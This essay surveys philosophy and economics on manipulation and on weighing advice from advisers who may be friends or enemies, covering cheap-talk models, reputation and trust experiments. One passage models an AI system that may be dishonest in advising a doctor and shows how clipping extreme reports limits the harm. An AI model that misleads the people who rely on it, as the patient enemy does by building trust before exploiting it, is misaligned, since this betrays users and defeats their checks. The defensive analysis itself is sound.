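The well-meaning manipulator has read the café's lease and seen that the rent doubles after two years, which would ruin Tonya. She won't listen to him, so he falsely tells her that all her friends are laughing at the plan. She keeps her job and is better off. "Manipulator" accurately describes his method, but Tonya would be wrong to conclude from it that he wished her harm or that the café was a good idea.

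Philosophers disagree about how to judge manipulation that helps the person being manipulated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case in which Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into staying away. It seems plausible that he did the right thing on balance, but also that it would have been better to find another way. Massimo Renzo objects to this kind of help because Irving is still imposing an end on Tonya, even if that end is her own happiness. Sunstein (2016), in *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity*, recommends separating the questions of what manipulation is, what is wrong with it, and when it might be justified. One can then call Irving's tactic manipulative without deciding whether he should have used it.

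Gorin argues that Noggle overlooks manipulators who try to get people to do what those people have good reason to do. The objection is weak against the version where Irving lies to Tonya about her friends, because he is trying to give her a false belief, whatever he hopes she will do with it. It is stronger in Klenk's example of a school cafeteria manager who puts healthy food where pupils are most likely to take it, because the manager wants them to eat well and does not need them to believe anything false.

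The self-interested Irving is Tonya's flatmate and cannot pay the rent without her. He tells her so, then shows her the clause that doubles the café's rent and suggests she ask an accountant to check it. His motive does not make him manipulative, although many people would say it does. Machiavelli said that a prince could never trust a minister who sought his own profit in everything. But Irving has helped Tonya see her own reasons, and she knows enough about his interest to allow for it. Klenk similarly argues that a marketer who puts up a poster listing a medicine's real benefits need not care about the people who read it to avoid manipulating them.

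This verdict depends on what else Irving would have tried, which Tonya cannot observe. If he would have switched to a sob story had the lease not impressed her, Klenk would say he was manipulating her even while he showed her the lease. Tonya would have heard the same words and seen the same document either way. She can still check the clause without knowing what he would have done.

The sincere but wrong Irving also goes through the lease with her, but he misreads it. The rent is actually fixed for ten years, and the café would have done well. Noggle thinks this Irving is not a manipulator, just as someone who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat is not a liar. Some philosophers judge the resulting beliefs by whether they are in fact faulty, whatever the influencer thinks of them. An honest mistake might then count as manipulation, which is a good reason to prefer Noggle's version.

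The two labels fit this Irving worst. Calling him a manipulator accuses him of something he did not do, while calling him a guide suggests that Tonya should follow him. Some financial advisers also believe in the bad products they recommend. Tonya needs to know whether Irving can read a lease, but his evident honesty may discourage her from asking. Sincerity is not always to someone's credit, either. Noggle thinks a sincere racist who stirs up racial fears may be worse than a manipulator who only pretends to be racist, because the sincere one really holds those views.

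In the mixed case, Irving worries about Tonya's savings and also needs her share of the rent. He shows her a real clause in the lease, then sulks for a week. Calling him either a manipulator or a guide would be wrong about part of what he did. If Tonya decides he is a manipulator, she may ignore the clause, which is true whoever points it out. If she decides he is a guide, she may take his sulking as evidence of how bad the café would be. She would do better to judge each thing he does separately.

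The three questions have separate answers, but one answer can be evidence about another. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2015) asks why someone who really cared about a person's welfare would not simply try to persuade them. Manipulation suggests that the manipulator has his own agenda, unless time is short or the person cannot deliberate properly. The inference is weaker for Irving, who has already tried giving reasons and failed. Sunstein also worries that even kind manipulators often know too little about the other person's situation, tastes and values. Tonya may know that she would rather fail with a café than spend another ten years in an office, and Irving could trick her into staying without ever learning this.

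### Manipulation by degrees

Each method so far has either helped Tonya see her reasons or failed to, but Sunstein thinks manipulation comes in degrees. He counts an attempt to influence someone's choice as manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage their capacity to reflect and deliberate. He leaves "sufficiently" vague on purpose. Subliminal advertising is clearly manipulative and a sign warning of deer on the road clearly is not, but a vivid presentation of a particular mortgage's advantages might or might not be.

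One of Sunstein's examples is a public health message that people will triple their chance of dying from heart disease if they do not do a certain thing. If the chance rises from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000, the message is true, but it sounds much more alarming than two extra deaths among 100,000 people. Sunstein thinks one can reasonably call this manipulation, though mild, and that it might be justified if it saved enough lives.

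Irving could do the same. Suppose opening the café would raise Tonya's risk of bankruptcy from 1% to 3%. He could give her both figures, say that the risk triples and then give the figures, or say only that it triples. He could also say only that it triples, and do so late at night, when he knows she has been lying awake worrying about money. Each version does less than the one before to help her weigh the risk, and it is hard to say where manipulation begins.

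Sunstein also weighs the degree of manipulation together with the manipulator's motives and knowledge. He thinks even strong manipulation can be acceptable on grounds of welfare if the manipulator is benign and well informed, though it remains objectionable on grounds of autonomy and dignity. He considers even mild manipulation unacceptable if the manipulator is malign or uninformed. This puts a kind but ignorant adviser in the same group as a swindler. The grouping makes sense for judging how much damage they might do, since Tonya loses as much money either way, but it is a poor guide to how much to blame them.

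According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Shlomo Cohen argues in a 2025 book that no set of conditions defines manipulation. He thinks an influence is more or less manipulative depending on how many of manipulation's typical features it has and how strongly it has them. These features include exploiting someone's psychological weaknesses and hiding how the influence works. He sees no clear boundary between manipulation and other influence. The online dispute over "frame control", a term for shaping how someone else sees a whole situation, is partly about where to draw such a boundary.

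Some cases are clear even though the boundary is blurred. When Irving invents a story about Tonya's friends laughing at her, he is manipulating her, and when he hands her the lease and suggests an accountant, he is probably not. Klenk calls manipulation "a binary affair", in which a person either manipulates or does not, and thinks that only its moral evaluation varies with the context. Noggle thinks ordinary moral practice distinguishes "fairly sharply" between offering counsel and manipulating. He can apply that distinction even to the series of bankruptcy warnings, where the wording changes by small steps, because his test is whether Irving is trying to make Tonya more frightened than Irving thinks the risk deserves. That intention is either present or absent. Real intentions are often less tidy, though, and the mixed Irving might not be able to say what he was trying to do.

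People also need to draw a line somewhere to act. Tonya has to decide whether to hold the story about her friends against Irving, and a court has to find for one side or the other. In a more recent book chapter, *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, Sunstein (2025) argues for a moral right not to be manipulated, but warns that a general legal right could be too vague and too broad. He would start by banning the worst practices, such as automatic enrolment in programmes that take people's money and time, and hidden terms, which a court can recognise without a theory of manipulation.

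In *The Law, Economics, and Psychology of Manipulation*, Posner (2016) argues that courts should give no remedy for manipulation that hurt nobody, just as they give none for harmless fraud. Under that rule, Tonya would have no claim in the case where Irving saved her from a ruinous lease by lying to her. That seems sensible for a court, but she could still reasonably be angry with him.

Blaming someone for manipulation requires knowing more about his thinking than most people can find out. Suppose Smith makes Jones very angry. To decide whether Smith acted manipulatively, Noggle says, one would need to know how angry Smith thinks Jones ought to be, how angry Smith thinks Jones already is, and what effect Smith expects his words to have. Noggle concludes that teaching people to examine their own intentions is better than setting up a system of blame or punishment for manipulation. A manipulator's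 close friends and family are the most likely to know whether he is manipulating them, and they usually have better ways of stopping him than punishment.

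## An adviser who may be a friend or an enemy

Irving was hard to classify because his motives and methods were mixed. Economists often study a simpler case, in which the adviser is either a friend or an enemy and the listener does not know which. Even in these models, enemies often have good reason to tell the truth, and friends sometimes have good reason to lie.

### Cheap talk

Most of the models build on *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), which studies an adviser whose motives the listener knows. He has information that she lacks. She makes the decision, and he would like it to come out a little differently than she would. His advice is what economists call cheap talk, meaning that he gives up nothing by sending a message and she cannot verify it when she receives it.

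Suppose a mechanic inspects a car and learns how much its owner ought to spend on repairs. The right amount is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000. The mechanic wants her to spend $100 more than the right amount, and she knows this. He cannot credibly name an exact figure, because if she believed his figures, he would add $100 to them, and if she subtracted $100 to correct for this, he would add $200.

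The mechanic can credibly tell her whether the car needs a little work or a lot. Suppose he says "a little" when the right amount is below $300 and "a lot" when it is above. She will then spend $150 or $650, the average right amount for each message. When the right amount is exactly $300, he would like her to spend $400, halfway between the two, so he does not mind which message he sends. Below $300 he prefers "a little" and above it "a lot", so he has no reason to lie and she can believe him.

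In a cheap-talk equilibrium, neither side could do better by changing only their own behaviour. Sobel and Crawford proved that, under standard assumptions, the adviser in every such equilibrium divides the possibilities into intervals and reports only which one contains the truth. The closer the two sides' interests are, the more precise the advice can be. A mechanic who wanted an extra $50 could credibly distinguish three grades of repair, while one who wanted an extra $250 could tell the customer nothing useful. There is also always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the adviser's words have no connection to what he knows and the listener ignores them.

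Real listeners are less guarded than equilibrium theory predicts. Crawford (2019), in *Deceived while Rational?*, describes an experiment by Wang, Spezio and Camerer in which an adviser saw a number from 1 to 5 and chose a number to send the listener. The listener did best by guessing the true number, but in some versions the adviser did best if the guess was one or two higher. When the gap was two, a listener in equilibrium would ignore the message and always guess 3. The actual advisers exaggerated, but they still tended to send higher numbers when the true number was higher, and listeners believed them more than they should have. Crawford's explanation is that people start with the literal meaning of a message and take only a few steps of reasoning about the other person's motives.

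### The enemy's good record

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, considered a listener who, unlike the mechanic's customer, does not know what her adviser wants. He may be a friend, who wants what she wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite, and she can judge only by how he has behaved. His reputation is the probability she assigns to his being a friend. In Crawford's summary, friends always tell the truth, while enemies tell it until they get a sufficiently important opportunity to lie, and then exploit the trust they have built.

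Suppose an enemy could make $500 by misleading a client about her car insurance this year, and expects to make $50,000 by misleading her about the sale of her house next year. If she catches him misleading her this year, she will not ask him about the house, so he tells her the truth about the insurance. Until the house comes up, his advice is as good as a friend's. A client who never faces a decision that large could benefit from an enemy's advice her whole life. Sobel concludes that long-term arrangements can make sense even without binding contracts.

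The enemy's honesty about insurance is weak evidence of what he will do about the house. How weak depends on how often enemies lie along the way. Take a simplified case in which the client starts at even odds, friends always tell the truth, and she can check every report afterwards. If enemies tell the truth 90% of the time, then after n true reports the probability that her adviser is a friend is

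1 / (1 + 0.9ⁿ)

because a friend would certainly have produced that record, and an enemy would have produced it with probability 0.9ⁿ. Other kinds of enemy give very different results.

| True reports in a row | If enemies tell the truth half the time | If enemies tell the truth 90% of the time | If enemies tell the truth until the decisive day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 53% | 50% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 74% | 50% |
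| 30 | almost 100% | 96% | 50% |

A good record quickly rules out an impulsive liar. A good record takes much longer to rule out someone who lies one time in ten, and it never rules out a patient enemy. In the earlier savings example, a client needed to be 89% sure that her adviser was a friend. Twenty true reports would make her that sure if enemies lie one time in ten, but no number would be enough if they tell the truth until her savings are at stake. Gorin's man was that patient, giving two months of honest advice to prepare for a single lie.

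The client might hope to keep an enemy honest by threatening never to listen to him again if he lies. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) examines this threat when the adviser is the only expert available. Carrying it out would leave the client with nobody to ask, so after a lie both would gain by agreeing to start afresh. An adviser who foresees this has less to fear from lying. The paper proves that when such agreements are possible, the client always does worse, by a definite margin, than the best result the threat could otherwise have secured. A client with a second adviser could probably make the threat more believable.

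In the simplified case, a client who catches one false report knows her adviser is an enemy. *Using Privileged Information To Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extended Sobel's model to advisers whose information is sometimes wrong. Suppose friends are right 80% of the time. Enemies have equally good information but reverse it one time in ten, so they are right 74% of the time. If the client starts with a 50% probability that her adviser is a friend, one wrong report lowers it only to 43%. If she instead receives ten reports and eight are right, the probability is 52%, so she has learned almost nothing about whether the adviser is a friend.

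Honest mistakes also damage a friend's reputation. About one friend in eight will get six or fewer reports right out of ten, and a client who sees exactly six right should put the probability that the adviser is a friend at 36%. Benabou and Laroque studied insiders and market gurus, whose announcements can move prices. Because the public can never be sure which of them are lying, opportunists can lie repeatedly. Benabou and Laroque suggest restricting trading by insiders to reduce what they can gain from a lie.

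These clients at least learn afterwards whether each report was right. In *Bayesian Doublespeak* (Cheng and Hsiaw, 2022), people receive an endless series of reports about one question but do not see the answer. Suppose a doctor keeps reporting evidence on whether a drug works, and each piece of evidence points the right way 75% of the time. An honest doctor reports it faithfully. A doctor paid by the drug company ignores the evidence and makes up reports, 75% of them favourable, so they look exactly like an honest doctor's reports on a drug that works.

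A patient thinks there is a 50% chance that her doctor is honest and, independently, a 50% chance that a drug works. After the doctor reports that the drug works, she will be 67% sure that it does, and further favourable reports from the same doctor will not change that. Her probability that the doctor is honest falls to 33%, because a dishonest doctor would have sent a favourable report whether or not the drug worked, while an honest one would have done so only if it worked. An honest doctor therefore loses reputation by truthfully reporting that a drug works.

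### Why a friend might lie

Sobel assumes that the friend tells the truth. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, let the friend, like the enemy, choose what to say, and found that the friend may lie. His opening example is a social scientist advising a policy maker on affirmative action. She is not racist, but she has concluded that affirmative action is a poor way to address racism. A racist adviser would oppose it too, so if she says what she thinks, the policy maker will consider her more likely to be racist and will discount her advice on other subjects. If she cares enough about those subjects, she will recommend affirmative action even though she believes it is a mistake.

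Another of Morris's examples, an investor with a financial adviser, illustrates the model's two rounds. Each round has a new asset, equally likely to be good or bad. The adviser gets a private indication of which it is, and the indication is right with probability g, which is more than a half but less than 1. With probability r he is a good adviser, who wants what the investor wants. Otherwise he is biased and wants her to buy as much as possible, perhaps because he has surplus stock to unload.

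The adviser says "buy" or "don't buy". The investor then decides how much to buy, and the more confident she is that the asset is good, the more she should buy. Afterwards they both see how the asset turned out, she revises her opinion of the adviser, and the second round begins.

Morris solves the game backwards. In the second round nobody has a reputation left to protect, so a good adviser reports honestly and a biased one always says "buy". Only a good adviser would ever say "don't buy", so the investor believes it completely. "Buy" is harder to interpret. If the asset is good, she hears it with probability rg from a good adviser and 1 − r from a biased one. If the asset is bad, she hears it with probability r(1 − g) from a good adviser and again 1 − r from a biased one. Dividing the chance of hearing "buy" about a good asset by the total for both kinds gives the probability that the asset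 is good:

(1 − r + rg) / (2 − r)

If she is sure an adviser is good and his accuracy is g = 0.8, his advice to buy raises her confidence in buying from 50% to 80%. If his reputation is r = 0.75, it rises to 68%, and at r = 0.25 only to 54%, so she hardly acts on the advice. A good adviser therefore wants a good reputation even if he isn't vain, because without one she will hardly act on even his best advice.

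Suppose that advice in the first round carries some information. Then a biased adviser must say "buy" more often than a good one. If he didn't, he could say "buy" without damaging his reputation, and because this gets the investor to buy more, he would say it every time. So the investor has reason to think worse of anyone who says "buy" and better of anyone who says "don't buy".

Suppose the adviser starts with a reputation of 50%, g is 0.8, and a biased adviser cares equally about both rounds. In this case, a biased adviser always says "buy". If good advisers are honest, the investor's opinion changes as follows.

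| First-round advice | How the asset turns out | Adviser's new reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Buy | Good | 44% |
| Buy | Bad | 17% |
| Don't buy | Good or bad | 100% |

An investor trusts an adviser less after he recommends an asset that does well, because a good adviser would have recommended such an asset 80% of the time and a biased one would have recommended it every time. If he wrongly warns her off a good asset, she trusts him completely, because only good advisers ever warn her off anything.

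Suppose a good adviser gets an indication that the first asset is good. If he says "buy", the investor will think it 60% likely to be good, and if he says "don't buy", only 20%. Honesty serves her better in the first decision, but lying would make her believe him completely in the second. Morris assumes that the investor's loss grows with the square of her error. Under that assumption, the good adviser in this example stays honest until the second decision matters about twelve times as much as the first. Beyond that, he has reason to tell her not to buy an asset he thinks is good.

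His lie is manipulation by Noggle's test, because he is trying to give her a false belief. Yet he wants exactly what she wants, and he lies so that he can be more useful to her later. If she could see his motives, she would rightly classify him as a friend, but she would still be wrong to take his word about the first asset.

The lie also tends to fail. When good advisers say "don't buy" more often, saying "buy" hurts an adviser's reputation even more, and the investor is less inclined to believe it. A biased adviser then has less to gain from "buy", so he too starts saying "don't buy". Morris proves that if the second decision matters enough compared with the first, the two types behave alike and first-round advice carries no information. This happens because the good adviser wants so strongly to be distinguished from the biased one.

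This complete loss of information is certain only when the first decision is relatively unimportant. But a longer relationship does not necessarily help. Morris gives an example with endless rounds in which honest communication can fail however patient the good adviser is.

### Whether to keep track

An investor might do better not to keep track of her advisers at all. Morris separates three effects of keeping track, two of which help her. In the discipline effect, biased advisers give less biased advice to protect their reputations. In the sorting effect, the investor learns something about which type of adviser she has. The third, the political correctness effect, hurts her because good advisers avoid honest statements that would make them look biased.

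How often a biased adviser tells the truth depends on how much he has to gain from a better reputation. In one of Morris's examples, the adviser cares ten times as much about the second decision as about the first. He often tells the truth when his reputation is middling, because one report can change it a lot. When his reputation is very high or very low, one report makes little difference, so he lies most of the time. His concern for his reputation therefore gives much less protection to an investor who has come to trust him almost completely.

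Any of the three effects can be the largest. When the first decision matters to the investor at least as much as the second, good advisers remain honest in both rounds, and keeping track can only help. If first-round advice has become babble, keeping track neither disciplines advisers nor helps her sort them, and she would have been better off if she could have promised to forget the advice. Such a promise is difficult for one person to make, but the forgetting can happen naturally when the second decision is made by a different person who has not seen the first.

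Morris's result holds only if the investor knows which way a biased adviser leans. In Sobel's model, the enemy wants her to buy bad assets and avoid good ones, so neither "buy" nor "don't buy" is suspicious, and a friend can tell the truth without looking like an enemy. Morris's result also requires that the adviser's information be fallible and impossible to prove. If he could show afterwards what he had seen, as a doctor can with a scan, concern for his reputation would keep him honest.

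Advisers also worry about looking incompetent. In *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025), experts whose reputations depend on results become cautious about proposing risky options, and an institution can encourage them to propose such options by paying more for success. In *The Confidence Game* (2026), a study of people delegating to AI systems, advisers can differ in both honesty and ability. This is closer to the position of most clients, who have to wonder after a bad result whether the adviser was lying, ignorant or unlucky.

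### Limiting how far advice can move you

So far the listener has needed some idea of how an enemy behaves. *Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) drops this requirement. The listener knows the probability that the adviser honestly reports what he believes, and prepares for the worst the adviser could do otherwise. Dworczak and Smolin had AI systems in mind, because a user may be unable to tell whether a strange recommendation is an error or something worse, but the mathematics applies to any adviser.

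Suppose a patient is equally likely to be sick or healthy, and a doctor consults an adviser who knows which. The adviser is honest with probability 40%. If a dishonest adviser always lied, 60% of reports would be false, and the doctor would be right more often than not by believing the opposite of what she heard. A dishonest adviser does more harm by lying five times in six, because then exactly half of all reports are true and the doctor learns nothing. He cannot do this when the probability of honesty is above one half, because true reports would outnumber false ones even if he always lied. With two possible states, advice therefore becomes useful only when the adviser is more likely to be honest than dishonest.

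When the adviser is more likely to be honest than dishonest, the listener does best to accept moderate advice as it stands and to treat extreme advice as if it were more moderate. Dworczak and Smolin call the range of reports she accepts the trust region. With two states, she replaces a report outside this range with the nearest end of it, which they call clipping. The policy works because a dishonest adviser would choose the report that moved her furthest in the wrong direction, and clipping limits how far any report can move her.

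In their example, a doctor decides whether a patient needs more tests. She has evidence from an interview, and an AI system reads the X-ray and reports the probability that the patient is sick. Testing a healthy patient is as bad as failing to test a sick one. The doctor's evidence and the system's could each point to any probability from 0 to 100%, all equally likely. Their formula gives these trust regions.

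| Probability that the system is honest | Reports the doctor should accept as they stand |
|---|---|
| 50% or less | None |
| 60% | 45% to 55% |
| 75% | 36% to 64% |
| 90% | 24% to 76% |
| 99% | 8% to 92% |

Suppose the system has a 75% probability of being honest and reports a 99% chance that the patient is sick. From her own evidence alone, the doctor would put the chance at 30%. If she took the report at face value and combined it with her evidence, she would be about 98% sure and would order tests. Clipping the report to 64% leaves her only 43% sure, so she doesn't order them. No report, however confident, would lead her to order tests unless her own evidence gave at least some support.

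The trust region also depends on which mistake is worse. If missing a sick patient is worse than ordering an unnecessary test, the region moves upwards, so the doctor accepts higher reports than before and is more sceptical of low ones, which indicate that the patient is well.

Sometimes an honest system really is 99% sure, and it may be right. Clipping then makes the doctor give too little weight to the best advice she will ever get from it. She accepts this to limit the harm from trusting the system when she shouldn't.

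A person with only two options and no information of her own cannot use this compromise, because advice either changes her choice or doesn't. Dworczak and Smolin find that she should normally follow all of it or none. Suppose an investment is equally likely to gain $300 or lose $100. Without advice, she would invest and make $100 on average. An honest adviser who knows the outcome would have her invest only in the good case, for an average gain of $150. The worst adviser would have her invest only in the bad case, for an average loss of $50. She does better following the advice than investing without it only if the adviser is honest with probability above 75%.

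The general threshold in this case is the larger of the two average amounts divided by their sum, here 150/(150 + 50). It matches the earlier rule for following advice when the alternative is investing anyway. The threshold is never below one half, and it is high when one option is so much better on average that the listener needs little help.

When there are more than two possible states, much less honesty may be enough. Suppose a car could have any one of ten faults, all equally likely, and a mechanic who knows which it is tells the truth with probability 20%. Whatever he does the rest of the time, the fault he names will be the real one at least 20% of the time, compared with 10% for a guess. With so many false answers to choose from, his lies can't cancel out his true answers. Dworczak and Smolin prove that the threshold can be as low as one divided by the number of states, although for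 some kinds of information it stays at one half however many states there are. The listener also needs enough different options to make use of a small clue. For example, the car's owner can check the named fault first, and she loses little if the mechanic is lying.

The trust region is less useful if the listener cannot estimate the probability that the adviser is honest. She would usually have to estimate this from the adviser's record, and Sobel's patient enemy keeps a clean one. Preparing for the worst can also be too cautious. A salesman with surplus stock wants her to buy, and has no interest in harming her for its own sake. In the last round of Morris's game, she could therefore believe "don't buy" completely, even from someone she thought was probably biased. If she knows the direction of an adviser's bias, she should take it into account rather than discount strong advice in both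 directions.

### Starting small

People commonly test a new adviser on something minor first. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) gives a reason for letting the stakes grow, though in its model the listener's motives are in doubt. A manufacturer who knows the state of demand recommends a price to a retailer, who sets the price and may be biased. If the retailer shows that she is biased, the manufacturer stops giving her useful information. When the possible bias is large and her initial reputation is poor, both do best if the stakes start small and increase.

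In the version with two rounds, the share of the total stakes to leave for the second is

4b² / (1 + 4b²)

where b is the size of the possible bias, measured against the difference between high and low demand. A biased retailer who behaves well in the first round gives up b² for each unit at stake in that round. In return she gets information worth 1/4 for each unit at stake in the second. The formula makes the cost and the benefit equal. If b is 1, the manufacturer should leave 80% of the stakes for the second round, and if b is 2, about 94%. A larger possible conflict calls for a smaller start and faster growth.

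Suppose b is 1 and the manufacturer thinks there is a 60% chance that the retailer is biased. In equilibrium there is a 20% chance that she is biased and shows it in the first round. If she sets an unbiased price instead, the manufacturer's estimate falls to 50%, which is just low enough for him to keep telling her the truth. A biased retailer who does this will then follow her bias in the second round, which carries 80% of the stakes. The manufacturer accepts that risk because, on average, he does better sharing information even with a biased retailer than sharing none.

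The first round builds trust only because a biased retailer sometimes reveals her bias in it. If she always set an unbiased price, the manufacturer would learn nothing from it, and his estimate would stay at 60%, too high for him to tell her the truth in the second round. She would then gain nothing by behaving well in the first. Atakan and colleagues do not study a client testing an adviser, but such a test is also useful only if some bad advisers fail it, and Sobel's patient enemy would pass any test on car insurance. A better test is a small matter on which a bad adviser would gain something by lying and the client will later find out the truth. A plumber who could have sold her a new boiler, but fixed the old one with a $20 valve that lasts the winter, has given her better evidence than he would by correctly answering ten questions in which he had no stake. He may still be building a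 reputation to exploit on a larger job.

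## An experiment with an adviser whose interests change

Many real advisers are on the listener's side only some of the time, whereas in the economists' models an adviser is a friend or an enemy from the start, and the listener has to work out which. In *Inferring on the Intentions of Others by Hierarchical Bayesian Learning*, Diaconescu, Mathys and colleagues (2014) designed a game with an adviser whose interests change and studied how people dealt with him.

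Thirty-two young men took part in 16 pairs of strangers, each with a player and an adviser. Over 192 decisions, the player bet on whether a lottery would come up blue or green. A pie chart showed him the true odds, which favoured one colour by 75 to 25, 65 to 35 or 55 to 45. The adviser sat opposite him and received a hint about the actual result, which was right 80% of the time. The adviser then held up a blue or a green card, and the two men could not communicate in any other way. A correct bet added a point to the player's score, and a wrong or missed one took a point away.

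The player's pay rose with his score, and he earned a bonus if he finished high enough. The adviser earned a bonus only if the player's final score fell within certain ranges, which the player could not see.

| Player's final score | Player's bonus (Swiss francs) | Adviser's bonus (Swiss francs) |
|---|---|---|
| 35 to 50 | None | 20 |
| 66 to 94 | 10 | None |
| 95 to 110 | 10 | 10 |
| 111 to 115 | 10 | None |
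| Above 115 | 20 | None |

The researchers told the player, truthfully, that the adviser had incentives of his own and that his intentions might change.

### One game from start to finish

A player who ignores the adviser and always bets on the chart's favourite is right 65% of the time. He gains 0.3 points per decision on average and ends with about 58, just short of a bonus. If he follows an adviser who always reports his hint honestly, he gains 0.6 points per decision on average and ends with about 115. That gives him roughly an even chance of the top bonus, but the adviser will probably get nothing.

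Suppose the adviser starts out honest and the player follows him. After 70 decisions the player's score is about 42, inside the range that pays the adviser 20 francs. The adviser wants the score to stay there for the remaining 122 decisions, so he starts holding up the wrong colour. The player follows him for ten more decisions, and his score drops to 36. Then the player notices and bets against the adviser, which earns him 0.6 points per decision again, because a reversed hint is as informative as an honest one.

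By about the 103rd decision, the player has 50 points and is leaving the adviser's best range. The adviser's next best outcome is a final score between 95 and 110, so he goes back to showing the right colour. If the player takes five decisions to notice the change, he finishes with about 97 points, and both men earn 10 francs. If the player had reached 95 much earlier, the adviser would have had a reason to mislead him again.

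The adviser wanted his bonus throughout, but his interests matched the player's at some scores and opposed them at others. The player could not tell at which scores they switched.

### Keeping up with the adviser

A simple way to keep track of an adviser is to estimate how often he is right and adjust the estimate after each result:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (result − old estimate)

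The result is 1 if the advice was right and 0 if it was wrong. If a player thinks his adviser is right 80% of the time and then sees him get one wrong, a learning rate of 0.1 lowers the estimate to 72%, and a rate of 0.4 lowers it to 48%. No fixed rate suits every situation, because the low rate is better for a steady adviser, whose honest hints still fail one time in five, and the high rate is better for an adviser who has just changed sides.

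The model that best fitted the players' choices includes a second estimate, of how fast the adviser's intentions are changing, which adjusts the learning rate. After a run of surprises, the player decides that the adviser has become changeable and gives more weight to each new result. When the advice becomes steady again, he goes back to making small corrections. To make each choice, he takes a weighted average of the evidence from the advice and the chart. The more changeable he thinks the adviser is, the less consistently his choices follow that average.

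Diaconescu and colleagues compared 12 models, including some with a fixed learning rate and some in which the player used only the chart or only the advice. They estimated a 78% chance that the full model described a randomly chosen player, against 4% for the runner-up. Eight times during the game, the players also had to say whether the adviser was helpful, misleading or uninformative. Their answers matched the full model's estimates of the adviser's reliability, but not those of the fixed-rate model. The players need not have done the model's calculations consciously.

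On average the players were right 73% of the time, which comes to about 88 points. This was better than they could have expected from the chart alone, but they could have made more use of the advice. They gave it an average weight of 0.39 and the chart 0.61. For example, a player might believe his adviser is right 80% of the time and see him show blue when the chart gives blue only a 35% chance. Those weights would make the player 53% confident in blue, while the rules of probability would make him 68% confident. Some of this caution was probably sensible, because he knew the chart was accurate and had to guess about the adviser.

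Nine of the 16 advisers changed sides as the payments encouraged them to, and their advice was right 74% of the time. Four others helped throughout and said afterwards that they had aimed for the range in which both men earned a bonus, because it seemed fair.

The remaining three advisers tried to confuse their players from the beginning. Their advice was right 56% of the time, and they were the only advisers to earn the 20 francs. Like Dworczak and Smolin's most harmful adviser, they mixed truth and lies, so their players had little to gain from believing the opposite of what they said. Their players did learn to disregard them, giving their advice an average weight of only 0.19.

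Players also differed in how fast they noticed a change. Two had advisers who were helpful for the first half of the game and misleading after that. One came to think his adviser was right about 90% of the time, then revised his opinion quickly when the advice turned bad. The other was much slower, because he had expected his adviser to change little.

### The blindfolded adviser

To test whether the adviser's intentions mattered, the researchers also had each pair play a version in which the adviser was blindfolded. He drew his card from one of six decks, and the player could see which. Cards from some decks were right 80% of the time, and cards from others 20%. A player who had learned which decks were which could have been right 80% of the time by following the first kind and doing the opposite of the second. The players were right 64% of the time, about what they would have scored using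 the chart alone, and the weight they gave the advice fell to 0.28.

Diaconescu and colleagues conclude that people rely more on advice when someone gives it intentionally. That may be right, but the two versions also differ in other ways. Keeping track of six decks is harder than keeping track of one man. Some of the decks were also usually wrong, while most of the human advisers were usually right.

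The study had only 16 players, all men aged 19 to 30. The researchers left women out because people tend to see women as more trustworthy, which could have complicated the pairings. The strategy groups had nine, four and three advisers, so comparisons between them are only suggestive. The players were also warned that the adviser might turn against them, and they learned the result of every bet. People taking advice often lack these advantages.

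### True clues from a misleading source

A player in the lottery game who spots a lie can bet on the other colour. It is harder to know what to do about an adviser who misleads without lying. In *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, Fang, Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a researcher, funded by a drug company, who truthfully reports that some patients improved but leaves out that most did not.

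Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2026), in *When a helpful bias is unhelpful*, tested how people reason from information given by four types of provider. The learner had to guess the size and position of a hidden rectangle on a grid. The provider revealed a few points and had to label each one correctly as inside or outside the rectangle.

The first provider is helpful and marks the corners, so the learner should draw a rectangle that fits tightly around the inside points. The second reveals points at random. The third wants the learner to guess badly and thinks the learner trusts her. She might reveal a few points close together in the middle of a large rectangle, hoping the learner will draw a small one. The fourth also wants the learner to guess badly, but knows that the learner suspects her, so she reveals as little information as she can. Against the third provider, and usually against the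 fourth, the learner should favour large rectangles.

An earlier conference paper, *Inferring the truth from deception* (Alister, Ransom and Perfors, 2023), reported two experiments with this game, each with about 800 people. Half the participants read a story explaining the provider's aims, and the other half had only the clues. In the rounds that the researchers analysed, everyone saw the same clues, so any difference in the guesses had to come from what people believed about the provider. In the second experiment, participants also saw the true rectangle after every other round. These are the shares of participants who correctly identified their provider at the end of that experiment.

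| Provider | With a story | Without a story |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 94% | 76% |
| Random | 51% | 30% |
| Misleading | 81% | 3% |
| Uninformative | 82% | 47% |

The participants chose from four answers. The researchers accepted either "misleading" or "uninformative" for both unhelpful providers, so random guessing would have been right half the time. Only 3% of the people who met the misleading provider without a story recognised her as unhelpful. The rest took her for helpful or random, even though they had seen several of the true rectangles.

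With a helpful provider, people guessed much as an ideal reasoner would, with or without a story. With an unhelpful one, even people who knew her intentions guessed badly. In the first experiment, they mostly drew small rectangles around the points, as if she had been helping. In the second, seeing the true rectangles led people to draw looser ones, but only about as loose as they should be for random clues. Many said they hadn't known how to interpret the clues and had just guessed. There are few ways to help someone find a rectangle and many ways to mislead them, so a learner can know that a provider is hostile and still not know what to do.

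The 2026 article calls this pattern a "helpful bias". The conference paper had suggested that people might see through unhelpful providers more easily after playing the provider themselves. In a third experiment, reported in the later article, people with that experience had particular trouble with random clues. Perhaps they saw a purpose in these clues because they had just chosen clues for a purpose themselves.

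Guessing a hidden rectangle is very different from weighing ordinary advice, where people can draw on what they already know. The researchers also assumed that learners start out thinking every rectangle is equally likely. If people instead expected small or medium-sized ones, their guesses were more reasonable than they look.

### Children and liars

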